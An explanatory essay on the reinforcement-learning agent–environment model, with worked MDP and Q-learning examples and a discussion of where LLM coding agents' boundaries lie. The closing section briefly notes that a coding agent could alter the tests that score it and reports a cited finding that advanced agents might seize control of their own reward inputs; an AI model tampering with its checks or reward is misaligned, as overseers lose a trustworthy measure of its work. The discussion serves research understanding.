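# The agent–environment model of reinforcement learning, and other ways to build agents

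## What an agent is, and three claims about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. Researchers call the system the agent and its surroundings the environment. When the agent acts, the environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. Researchers also use this picture more loosely, as a general account of what an agent is. But people now build many agents in other ways, most visibly by connecting a language model (a system that produces text by predicting what comes next) to a computer and giving it instructions in English. It isn't obvious how much of the picture fits these agents.

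A small example is *mini-swe-agent*, a program from researchers at Princeton and Stanford that fixes software bugs. Its agent code is about 100 lines of Python. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues describe the design as "just a big loop" in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*. A person types a request, such as to fix an error in main.py. The program sends it to a language model, whose reply contains a command for the computer. The program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with another command. The loop ends when the model issues the command to exit.

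*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows one turn from a run of the earlier, larger system. The model has opened a 3,093-line file at line 401. It outputs a remark that the code needs to check that all the powers are the same, and a command that replaces lines 404 to 407. The program makes the edit and shows the updated file. If the new lines had contained a syntax error, a checker would have discarded the edit and the model would have had to try again.

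The model gets no reward in this loop for doing well, and its goal is stated in the text it reads. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reprints the instructions for one version of the small program: inspect the code, reproduce the fault where possible, change only what the task needs, run the available tests, and leave the tests unchanged.

Yang and colleagues call a language model an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. Their results give some idea of how much this loop helps. They used *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, and counted an issue as solved if the tests passed afterwards. On a subset of 300 issues, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% when it received files picked out by a search and had to write the repair in one go. It solved 11% when it could type commands into an ordinary shell (the text interface through which programmers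 run things), and 18% with the purpose-built commands of SWE-agent. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same throughout. The interactive runs cost more than ten times as much, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. These scores are now out of date. *mini-swe-agent* reports 74% on the benchmark's "Verified" version with Gemini 3 Pro, which is itself a generation old.

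### A broad definition and a narrow one

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the broadest definition in common use, which is that an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For software, reading a file can count as perceiving and writing one as acting, so the bug-fixer is an agent under this definition, and no experiment is needed to show it. The definition also covers many other things. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

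Russell and Norvig acknowledge that their definition of an agent is broad. They point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not for sorting the world into agents and non-agents.

Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. It never learns anything. There is a performance measure, one point for each clean square at each time step, but that belongs to whoever is judging the machine. The vacuum cleaner perceives where it is and whether there is dirt there, and never its score. Russell and Norvig still call it a rational agent, meaning one that picks the action with the best expected score, given what it has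 perceived and what its designer built in. (They add that a rational agent should learn what it can, and that an agent living off its designer's knowledge lacks autonomy. But if the designer knows the environment completely in advance, they accept that the agent need not learn.)

Sutton and Barto use "agent" more narrowly in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. Their agent is "the learner and decision maker", and the environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. Along with each new situation, the environment gives the agent a reward, which the agent tries to maximise over time. The definition therefore includes both learning and reward. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and it has to learn when to search, wait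 or recharge.

The bug-fixer makes decisions, but during a run it receives no reward and its weights do not change. It clearly meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, but fits Sutton and Barto's awkwardly at best, unless the growing conversation counts as a kind of learning. Below, "agent" means any system that chooses actions in response to what it observes.

### Policy, model, planning, training

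A policy is the rule that gives an action for each situation, and it need not be learned. The vacuum cleaner's rule is a policy, and so is the way a language model turns a conversation into its next command. According to Sutton and Barto, a policy can be anything from a lookup table to a long search, and it is enough by itself to determine behaviour.

The word "model" has two meanings here. Sutton and Barto mean a model of the environment, something that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation. People often call this a world model. A language model predicts text, and whether it also amounts to a world model is a separate question. Planning means deciding what to do by considering possible future situations before they happen, which requires a world model of some sort. A chess player is planning when they think through the opponent's replies, but not when they move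 on a feeling about the position.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, usually to predict that data, and then put to many uses. The language models in coding agents are foundation models, typically with further training. The ordinary code around them, such as the 100-line loop, is called a scaffold.

Training changes a model's weights. In Sutton and Barto's examples, training and use mostly happen together: the system acts, collects reward and adjusts as it goes. In the bug-fixer they are separate, and only the conversation changes during a run. This matters for any argument about where agents come from, because a system that receives no reward in use may have received plenty in training. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes techniques that adjust such agents with feedback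 from humans or other models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. *mini-swe-agent*'s developers also recommend their program to people who do reinforcement learning. In that case, the same loop runs with a reward attached, and the weights do change.

### A problem, a class of methods and a field

Sutton and Barto write at the start of their book that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods that work well on it, and the field that studies both. They say that failing to separate the problem from the methods is "the source of many confusions".

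Their example of tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) shows the gap well. The problem is to win as often as possible against an imperfect opponent whose habits nobody knows beforehand. One method is to keep a table with a number for every position, the estimated chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost and drawn ones get 0, and all the others start at 0.5. The player usually moves to the position with the highest number and now and then tries something else. After each of its ordinary moves it nudges the earlier estimate towards the later one:

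$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

Here $S_t$ is the position before the move, $S_{t+1}$ the position after it, $V$ the estimate, and $\alpha$ a small fraction that controls the speed of learning. If the estimates are 0.5 before the move and 0.9 after it, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the earlier estimate rises to 0.54. Over many games, wins and losses affect the estimates for the final positions first, then those for earlier positions, back to the opening ones.

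The player could also record how the opponent responds during its games, build a model of the opponent from the record, and then compute the best move in every position. This is usually done with dynamic programming, a family of methods that work out a best policy from a full description of the environment. Another approach, which imitates biological evolution, is to play many games with each of several policies, keep the policies that win most, vary them a little and repeat. All these methods address the same problem, but they use the player's experience very differently.

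Sutton and Barto define a reinforcement learning method as any effective way of solving reinforcement learning problems. They therefore include dynamic programming, even though it normally requires complete knowledge of the system and so leaves nothing to find out by trial. They admit that this "feels a little unnatural", but it is reasonable for a textbook because the theories for known and unknown environments are so closely related. They leave evolutionary methods out of the book because they consider them not especially well suited to the problem.

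However, this definition makes the claim that reinforcement learning is the only way to make an agent uninformative, because the claim is true no matter what anyone builds. Suppose someone assigns software repair a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Repairing software is now a reinforcement learning problem. Prompting a language model is an effective way to solve it, so prompting counts as a reinforcement learning method.

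From here on, "reinforcement learning method" means, more narrowly, a procedure that changes a policy by using rewards for actions the system itself tried. This is close to Sutton and Barto's opening description of a learner that isn't told what to do and must discover which actions bring reward by trying them. The tic-tac-toe table qualifies. Evolutionary search barely qualifies, because it keeps or drops policies according to the rewards they received. The definition excludes dynamic programming from a complete description of the environment, copying a teacher's moves, and writing instructions for a model whose training is over.

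### Three claims

People who say that reinforcement learning is the theory of agents might mean any of the following.

1. One can describe every agent as exchanging actions, states and rewards with an environment.
2. One can express every goal as a reward.
3. Only learning from reward produces agents.

Sutton and Barto come close to asserting the claim about description. They propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour reduces to three signals that pass between agent and environment: the choices, the basis for the choices, and the goal. They add that the framework may not represent all such problems usefully, and they set the reader an exercise to look for exceptions. Their proposal is limited to learning problems, whereas the claim also covers agents that never learn. A description can also fit a system without explaining it, as with the pocket calculator.

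The claim about goals is a version of what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. The hypothesis is about what rewards can express, so someone could accept it and still build a system that never receives a reward.

The claim that only learning from reward produces agents is harder to find stated outright. The closest Sutton and Barto come in their opening chapter is to argue that supervised learning, which is learning from examples labelled with the correct answer, is not adequate on its own for learning from interaction. Examples of good behaviour that are both correct and representative of every situation are often impractical to get, and in unfamiliar situations an agent has to learn from its own experience. That seems right,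 but it is an argument about acting well in situations the examples don't cover, and a system that acts badly there can still be an agent in the broad sense.

It is possible to accept some of these claims without the others, as some recent work does. Arunkumar and colleagues treat agents built on language models as a new paradigm, distinct both from agents that follow hand-written symbolic rules and from agents that learn by reinforcement. They argue that the designer's effort moves from training policies to writing prompts and connecting tools. Yet they still describe such an agent as working inside a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of the state of its environment. Their definition keeps most of reinforcement learning's description of an agent, listing states, observations, memory, tools and a policy, but it omits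 reward, the signal that reinforcement learning is named for. This suggests that the claim about description may hold better for actions and states than for rewards.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) reject the "only way" claim in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They quote Sutton and Barto's definition of agent and environment, then write that reinforcement learning "is not the only way of constructing agents". They point out that foundation models can perform planning tasks, citing Huang and colleagues (2022). They add that even a simple predictive algorithm can follow incentives to affect the world, depending on how developers train it. For example, citing Krueger and colleagues (2020), they say it might change its users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

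The passage is only a few sentences long, in a paper about harm, so its case depends mostly on the studies it cites. The two examples also fall short in different ways. A foundation model that writes a sensible plan has done part of an agent's work, but the plan has no effect on the world until something carries out the steps and reports back, as the bug-fixer's loop does. The predictor does affect the world, though nobody gave it that goal, and Chan and colleagues say only that such behaviour increases its agency, which they treat as a matter of degree with four characteristics. Given their proviso about training, a defender of the "only way" claim can also reply that the predictor did learn from an unintended reward, if the training procedure in effect rewards the algorithm for shifting its users' interests.

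## States, actions and rewards: the formal model

Sutton and Barto set out the reinforcement learning model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical description of an environment in which the next situation depends on the present situation, the agent's action and chance. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many situations, actions and rewards.

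One of the chapter's examples, a can-collecting robot, is small enough to solve by hand. The robot's battery has two levels, high and low. At each step the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it a can. When the charge is low, it can also go back to its base and recharge.

Sutton and Barto set the reward for a rescue at −3 but leave the other quantities as letters, so the other numbers here are only an illustration. Searching brings in two cans and waiting brings in one, at a reward of 1 per can. If the robot searches on a high charge, the charge stays high with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops to low. If it searches on a low charge, the charge stays low with probability 0.6. Otherwise the battery runs flat, the robot gets no cans, and someone has to rescue it and recharge the battery to high.

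### One turn of the interaction

Time runs in numbered steps. At step $t$ the agent receives the state $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. The record of a whole run is a trajectory:

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \ldots$$

The reward for the first action is numbered 1 because the environment produces it together with the next state. The robot's trajectory might begin high, search, 2, high, search, 2, low, recharge, 0, high. The battery counts as part of the environment here, even though it is inside the robot.

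A single function, $p$, describes how the environment responds:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s',\, R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s,\, A_{t-1} = a\}$$

This is the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$, given that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. For any one choice of $s$ and $a$, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. The robot's entire environment fits in seven rows:

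| State $s$ | Action $a$ | Next state $s'$ | Reward $r$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 2 | 0.8 |
| high | search | low | 2 | 0.2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 2 | 0.6 |
| low | search | high | −3 | 0.4 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 | 1 |

The function uses only the previous state and action, which is valid only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, a condition called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto advise treating it as a restriction on the state, not on the process. Suppose each search on a low charge made the next one more likely to drain the battery. "Low" would then no longer be an adequate state, but "low, after three searches" might be. Adding information to the state can often restore the property, which is partly why the model fits so many cases.

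In the bug-fixing program, the computer's latest output isn't a Markov state, because what will work next also depends on the earlier edits. The whole conversation comes closer, but it leaves out any file the language model hasn't opened. The partially observable version of the formal model covers cases like this.

### Return and value

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, which is the total of its future rewards. If the interaction never ends, a plain total can be infinite, so the usual definition gives later rewards less weight:

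$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a can collected one step later is worth 0.9 of a can now, and a can at every step for ever is worth 10. The second equality is simple but important, because it means that the return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. (Whether a total of this kind can express every goal is a separate question.)

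A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from starting there and following the policy. The value of an action in a state is the average return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards.

The highest value that any policy can achieve from state $s$ is $v_*(s)$. These best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

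$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\, r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the reward for one possible outcome plus the discounted value of the next state. The sum averages this term over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum selects the action with the highest average. Each state has one such equation, and in a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1 the system has exactly one solution.

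With $h$ for high and $l$ for low, the robot's two equations are:

$$v_*(h) = \max\{\,2 + 0.9\,[0.8\,v_*(h) + 0.2\,v_*(l)],\;\; 1 + 0.9\,v_*(h)\,\}$$

$$v_*(l) = \max\{\,0.9\,[0.4\,v_*(h) + 0.6\,v_*(l)],\;\; 1 + 0.9\,v_*(l),\;\; 0.9\,v_*(h)\,\}$$

The first equation has entries for searching and waiting, and the second has entries for searching, waiting and recharging. The entry for searching on a low charge has no immediate reward term because the expected reward for cans and the expected penalty for rescues cancel out: $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$.

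Suppose the best policy is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. Then $v_*(l) = 0.9\,v_*(h)$. Putting this into the first equation gives $v_*(h) = 2 + 0.882\,v_*(h)$, so $v_*(h)$ is about 16.9 and $v_*(l)$ about 15.3. To check the guess, one works out every action using these values:

| State | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | **16.9** | 16.3 | – |
| low | 14.3 | 14.7 | **15.3** |

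Nothing beats the guessed action in either row. Both equations therefore hold, and the policy is optimal.

When its charge is low, the robot does best to recharge, even though recharging earns no immediate reward, but only if the discount rate $\gamma$ is high enough. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, so the robot should wait, since one guaranteed can is better than an average of zero. Recharging becomes the better choice once $\gamma$ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Two tasks with the same states, actions and rewards can therefore have different best policies if their discount rates differ.

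### Three ways to arrive at the same policy

Someone who has the seven-row table can calculate the policy without running the robot at all. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, turns the Bellman equation into an instruction:

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\, r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_k(s')\,\bigr]$$

The calculation starts with a value of 0 for both states and applies the instruction to each of them repeatedly. The first sweep gives 2 for high and 1 for low, and the second gives 3.62 and 1.9. In both sweeps, waiting looks like the best action on a low charge, because the values don't yet reflect much of what a recharged robot can earn later. In the third sweep, recharging has a higher value than waiting, 3.26 to 2.71, and it stays higher. The policy is correct from then on, though the values take about 50 sweeps to come within 0.1 of the right answer.

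The method needs the complete table and enough computing power to go through every state. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states. At a million states per second, one sweep would take about three million years, though Sutton and Barto say only that it would take over a thousand.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without the table. The textbook section *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes the learner's position: it starts out with only the possible states and actions, and nobody gives it the dynamics or the reward function. The robot keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the value of each action in each state, five numbers in all. After every step it adjusts one of them:

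$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\,\bigr]$$

As in the tic-tac-toe example, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose that partway through training, the robot's estimate for searching on a low charge is 8, and its best estimate for any action on a high charge is 10. It searches on a low charge, runs flat, receives −3 and comes back fully charged. Based on this one experience, the value would be $-3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 6$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 8 to 6, and becomes 7.8.

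If the search had gone well, the robot would have had two cans and a low charge. With a best estimate of 9 for that state, the experience would have given a value of $2 + 0.9 \times 9 = 10.1$, and the estimate would have risen to 8.21. Over many searches, about six in ten go well, so the estimates come to reflect the probabilities in the table, although the robot never stores those probabilities.

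Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the best possible action values with probability 1, under certain conditions. The rewards must be bounded, the learner must keep a separate entry for every state and action, it must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink, but not too fast. A step size of one divided by the number of times the robot has tried that action in that state is suitable. Under these conditions, the robot's five estimates approach the five numbers in the table of checks, and choosing the largest in each state gives the same policy as value iteration. The theorem concerns the limit, so it can't be used to predict how often the robot will run its battery flat while learning. It also depends on the table of entries, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations.

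The third way is for an engineer to write two lines of code:

```
if charge == "high": search
if charge == "low":  recharge
```

The engineer may have worked out these two lines algebraically, or may have just assumed that rescues were worth avoiding. The lines happen to be optimal, but common sense could easily have produced a worse rule. From a high charge, always searching has a value of 14.4, and searching on high and waiting on low has a value of 13.6. The two lines contain no reward or estimate of value, and the robot that runs them never learns anything.

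Once the Q-learner has finished learning and stopped experimenting, the three robots behave identically. The same MDP describes their task and the same $\pi$ describes their behavior, so an observer could not tell them apart from a complete log of their states and actions. The model describes a task and a way of behaving, but not how the policy came about. Showing that a system fits the model therefore does not show that it learned from reward.

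*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. It regards Q-learning as just one example of the logic that could underlie an agent. The paper considers reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents, but objects that its mathematics treats the agent mainly as a means of solving the MDP. The three robots support this point, since nothing in the MDP distinguishes them.

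The robots differ in what process, if any, is still revising the policy, and changing the environment can reveal this difference. Suppose someone fits a battery that never runs flat, although the gauge still drops to low. Searching all the time now has a value of 20 from either level, while the engineer's rule still has a value of only 16.9 from high and 15.3 from low. A Q-learner could learn the better policy from experience if it was still exploring and its step size hadn't shrunk to almost nothing. Value iteration could also find it, but only after someone corrected the table.

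### Exploration and credit

Unlike the calculation and the engineer's rule, reinforcement learning proper involves learning by trial and error. Its feedback is fairly limited because, as Sutton and Barto put it, a reward indicates how good an action was, but not whether it was the best or worst available.

A learner can therefore get stuck with a mediocre action, even in an environment as small as the robot's. Suppose all five estimates start at 0 and the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate. It begins on a low charge and happens to wait. Someone brings a can, so the estimate for waiting rises to 0.1, while those for the other two actions available stay at 0. Waiting now has the highest estimate and leaves the charge low, so the robot goes on waiting for ever. The estimate for waiting climbs towards 10, but the robot never discovers that recharging could have been worth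 over 15.

The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions with noisy rewards, for 1,000 steps. A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate found the best one in only about a third of the problems. It averaged a reward of about 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible. A learner that chose at random 10% of the time usually found the best action, but could never take it more than 91% of the time, because it kept choosing at random. A learner that did so 1% of the time improved more slowly but would eventually have done better. No setting is best for every problem, and the harm exploring can do depends on what can go wrong. When the robot tries searching on a low charge, it has to be rescued four times in ten.

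The other difficulty is that rewards can come long after the decisions that led to them. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the credit-assignment problem, the question of how a learner should divide credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it. The robot earns nothing for recharging, only for the cans it collects afterwards. Q-learning handles this with the term $\gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$. Once the robot has learned that searching on a high charge is valuable, the next recharge adds part of that value to its estimate for the decision to recharge. In a longer task, as in tic-tac-toe, the value of a late reward spreads back to earlier decisions one step at a time.

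The weakness is that each of those steps relies on an estimate, which may be wrong. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares two versions of Q-learning with neural networks on recorded data. The standard version uses its own estimate after every step, while the other adds up several actual rewards before using an estimate. On long tasks the standard version built up larger errors in its values, and changing its settings did not fix the problem. The paper does not rule out that it might still succeed with, say, a much larger network and very slow learning.

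Counting more actual rewards also introduces error, because the recorded actions were often poor, and following them for several steps makes a good early decision look worse than it was. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) switches between the two approaches. It follows the recording past an action only if its current estimates rate that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives drawn from a policy that imitates the data. Otherwise it uses the one-step rule. This method did better than earlier remedies on long benchmark tasks, and it avoided the failures of both approaches on a test built like a combination lock.

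People who train language models as agents face the same problem. A coding agent may issue many commands before receiving a single pass-or-fail result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck in training models to reason and training them to act, and finds that it is harder when models act over many turns. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes credit assignment as a central challenge, particularly for decisions made long before the outcome. The paper's method for crediting individual actions raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points on five agent benchmarks.

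## Where the line between agent and environment is drawn

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The can-collecting robot's battery is therefore part of the environment, because the robot can choose to recharge but can't make the charge high just by choosing. The same rule places the robot's motors, joints and sensors outside the agent, along with an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, so the agent is usually smaller than the body.

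Sutton and Barto also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the agent's body. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its reward at will would have no task. The agent may still know exactly how its rewards are computed, because the line marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent can know everything about its environment and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

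An exercise in the chapter asks where the line should go for someone driving a car. The actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, or choices of where to drive. Sutton and Barto leave the reader to decide whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one.

Applied strictly, the rule moves the line inwards. A driver can't set the pedals arbitrarily, because a leg may cramp, and even muscles don't always respond as intended. But Sutton and Barto also allow destinations as actions, and they say that in practice the line is settled once someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards. So the rule seems to work best as a check on consistency. If the actions are destinations, the driver's skill at steering belongs to the environment and a missed turning is bad luck, like a traffic jam, whereas an agent whose actions are muscle twitches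 could learn to avoid the mistake.

One machine can also contain several such lines. In the can-collecting robot, the learning agent makes only the high-level choices. Other components steer the robot and move its arm, and they are part of the learning agent's environment. One of these components could also be a learning agent, with the order to search as part of its own state. The line may also move over time. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the split between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

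### What changes when the line moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the line between agent and environment changes some of the theory's central quantities. Its motivating example is a program that learns to play video games and shrinks each screen image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking could count as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal action values, the numbers that Q-learning is supposed to find, will generally differ.

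His smallest example has two situations, A and B, which come up equally often. Only one action is available, and its reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has only one candidate value function, which predicts 0.5 in both situations, as it would if a pre-processing step had erased the difference between them. If that step is part of the agent, there are two states with true values of 1 and 0, and the candidate is wrong about both. If it is part of the environment, there is one state where the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the candidate is correct.

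The standard guarantee for a policy learned from recorded data then comes out differently:

$$v^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; v^* - 2\sqrt{C\,(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^{\hat\pi}$ is the learned policy's average reward and $v^*$ is the best possible one. $C$ reflects how well the data cover the available actions and is 1 in this case. We can take $\epsilon$, the error from limited data, to be 0, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared gap between the best candidate and the true values. With one state the gap is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With two states the gap is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. Yet the learned policy is optimal in both cases, because there is only one action.

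Jiang proposes making no claims about individual states and using only averages over data that the learner could naturally encounter. A candidate function is valid if it meets two conditions. First, its average prediction must equal the average reward under every policy that the candidates could produce. Second, any other candidate's extra squared error must equal its mean squared distance from the valid one, so that fitting the data picks out the right function. The constant 0.5 meets both conditions, and the new guarantee is 0.5 wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn. Jiang extends the analysis to fitted Q-iteration, a relative of Q-learning that works on recorded data, where a function defined by similar averages replaces the optimal action values. He doesn't want to abolish the ordinary analyses, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to work with.

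The best achievable reward can also depend on where the line is drawn. Suppose the example had a second action that gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent that can tell A from B gets 1 every time, and one that can't averages 0.5 at best. The average return of any given policy from the usual starting point doesn't depend on the line, because anyone can measure it by running the policy.

At the extreme, the state can include the game's random-number generator, and then nothing in the game is random any more. A planner that saves and restores the computer's memory works with this kind of state. Jiang proves that demonstrations from an optimal player with such a view can be completely useless to a learner that sees less. (Some researchers go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the frame of reference, but Jiang's results don't need that.)

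### Three lines through a coding agent

For agents built on language models, the choice of line is a practical matter. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process and the agent as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. The history $h_t$ contains all the observations, actions and rewards so far. They say that the actions are mainly tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, but they also list calls to external tools as actions. The bug-fixing program fits their definition either way, and a third line takes in the program code around the model:

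| What counts as the agent | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, token by token | The computer's files and all text so far, including a half-written command | The next token | Usually 0 until the end, then 1 if the tests pass |
| The model, call by call | The computer's files and the conversation up to the latest output | A complete reply with its command | The same, or a number after each command |
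| Model, scaffold and memory together | Everything outside the system, such as the project and the user | Whatever leaves the system, such as an edit or a message | Whether the user got what they asked for, perhaps over many tasks |

If each token counts as an action, the environment usually only adds the token to the text, and the computer responds only when a token completes a command. A run of 40 commands at 250 tokens each is then 10,000 decisions with one reward at the end. With a discount rate of 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 for passing the tests would be worth about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ at the start of the run, compared with 0.67 if the same rate applied per command. Anyone who moves the line therefore has to change the discount rate too, or do without discounting.

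The hard part is to work out which of the 10,000 tokens mattered. Li and colleagues describe a popular training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), that doesn't really try. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores output $i$ by how far its reward $r_i$ lies above the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in an attempt's output gets the same score. If one attempt in four passes the tests, each token in its output scores about 1.73, including the tokens of a command that achieved nothing. Each token in a failed attempt's output scores about −0.58, even if it was part of a correct diagnosis.

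A later variant, DAPO, averages over all the tokens in the group instead of averaging within each output first, so that tokens in long outputs no longer count for less. Li and colleagues call this finer-grained credit assignment. But every token in an output still gets the same score, so a good command gets the same credit as a bad one in the same run.

If each call is one action, there are only 40 decisions, and each command can receive its own credit. Training still adjusts the probabilities of tokens, since the probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible commands of 50 tokens, so Q-learning can't find $\max_a$ by checking every command. Comparing two commands fairly is also awkward, because one would have to try both from the same situation, which means copying the computer as it was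 at that moment.

In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) formally defines an agentic machine in a way that fits this line between agent and environment. The machine is a triple $(S, p, h)$, where $S$ is a set of states, $p$ is a prompt function and $h$ is a harness (or scaffold) function. In state $x$, the language model receives the prompt $p(x)$ and returns a completion $c$, and the next state is $h(x, c)$. The prompt serves as an observation because it is all the model receives about the state, but the definition includes no reward.

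Recent definitions also support the widest line. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness, which builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of state. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent by its goals, a policy generator, memory, and an interface that fixes its possible actions and observations.

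Where the line is drawn changes how we interpret experiments. Yang and colleagues, for example, got a higher score from GPT-4 Turbo by giving it purpose-built commands. They put the same agent in an easier environment if the agent is just the model, but they built a better agent if it includes the scaffold.

Learning is messier when the line is drawn wide enough to include the scaffold and memory. Training can adjust the model's weights in small steps, but the scaffold is ordinary code and the memory is a set of notes. The notes change between tasks, so the policy changes even when the weights don't. A failure could come from the model, from a scaffold that left the relevant file out of the prompt, or from an outdated note. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) at least includes internal changes in its formal set-up, by splitting each action into a part that affects the environment and a part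 that affects only the agent's own state. Running a command would be an example of the first, and rewriting a note to oneself an example of the second.

In most coding agents, the scaffold determines what the model sees on the next turn, but in O'Connor's own system the model's completion is a program that determines this, and the harness only runs it. He proves that such a program could reproduce any computable scaffold that communicates with the model in the same way. Much of what used to be environment then belongs to the agent by Sutton and Barto's rule, because the model can now change it arbitrarily. Six existing models, none trained for this, each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks from a command-line benchmark. GPT-5.4, the one he studied most closely, mainly used this control to prune its context and chain tool calls together, and rarely tried anything more elaborate, such as delegating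 work to copies of itself.

### An agent inside its world

All three ways of drawing the line depend on the agent and environment being separable. But the bug-fixer's scaffold, its notes and the tests that decide its reward may be files on the same computer, where a command could alter them. One version of the program is instructed to leave the tests unchanged, which would be pointless if it could not change them. MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more general result from 2011, in which Ring and Orseau found that some kinds of advanced agent would maximise reward by taking direct control of their own inputs. Such an agent would still be following the rules of reinforcement learning, but its designers would have been wrong to assume that the reward was beyond its control.

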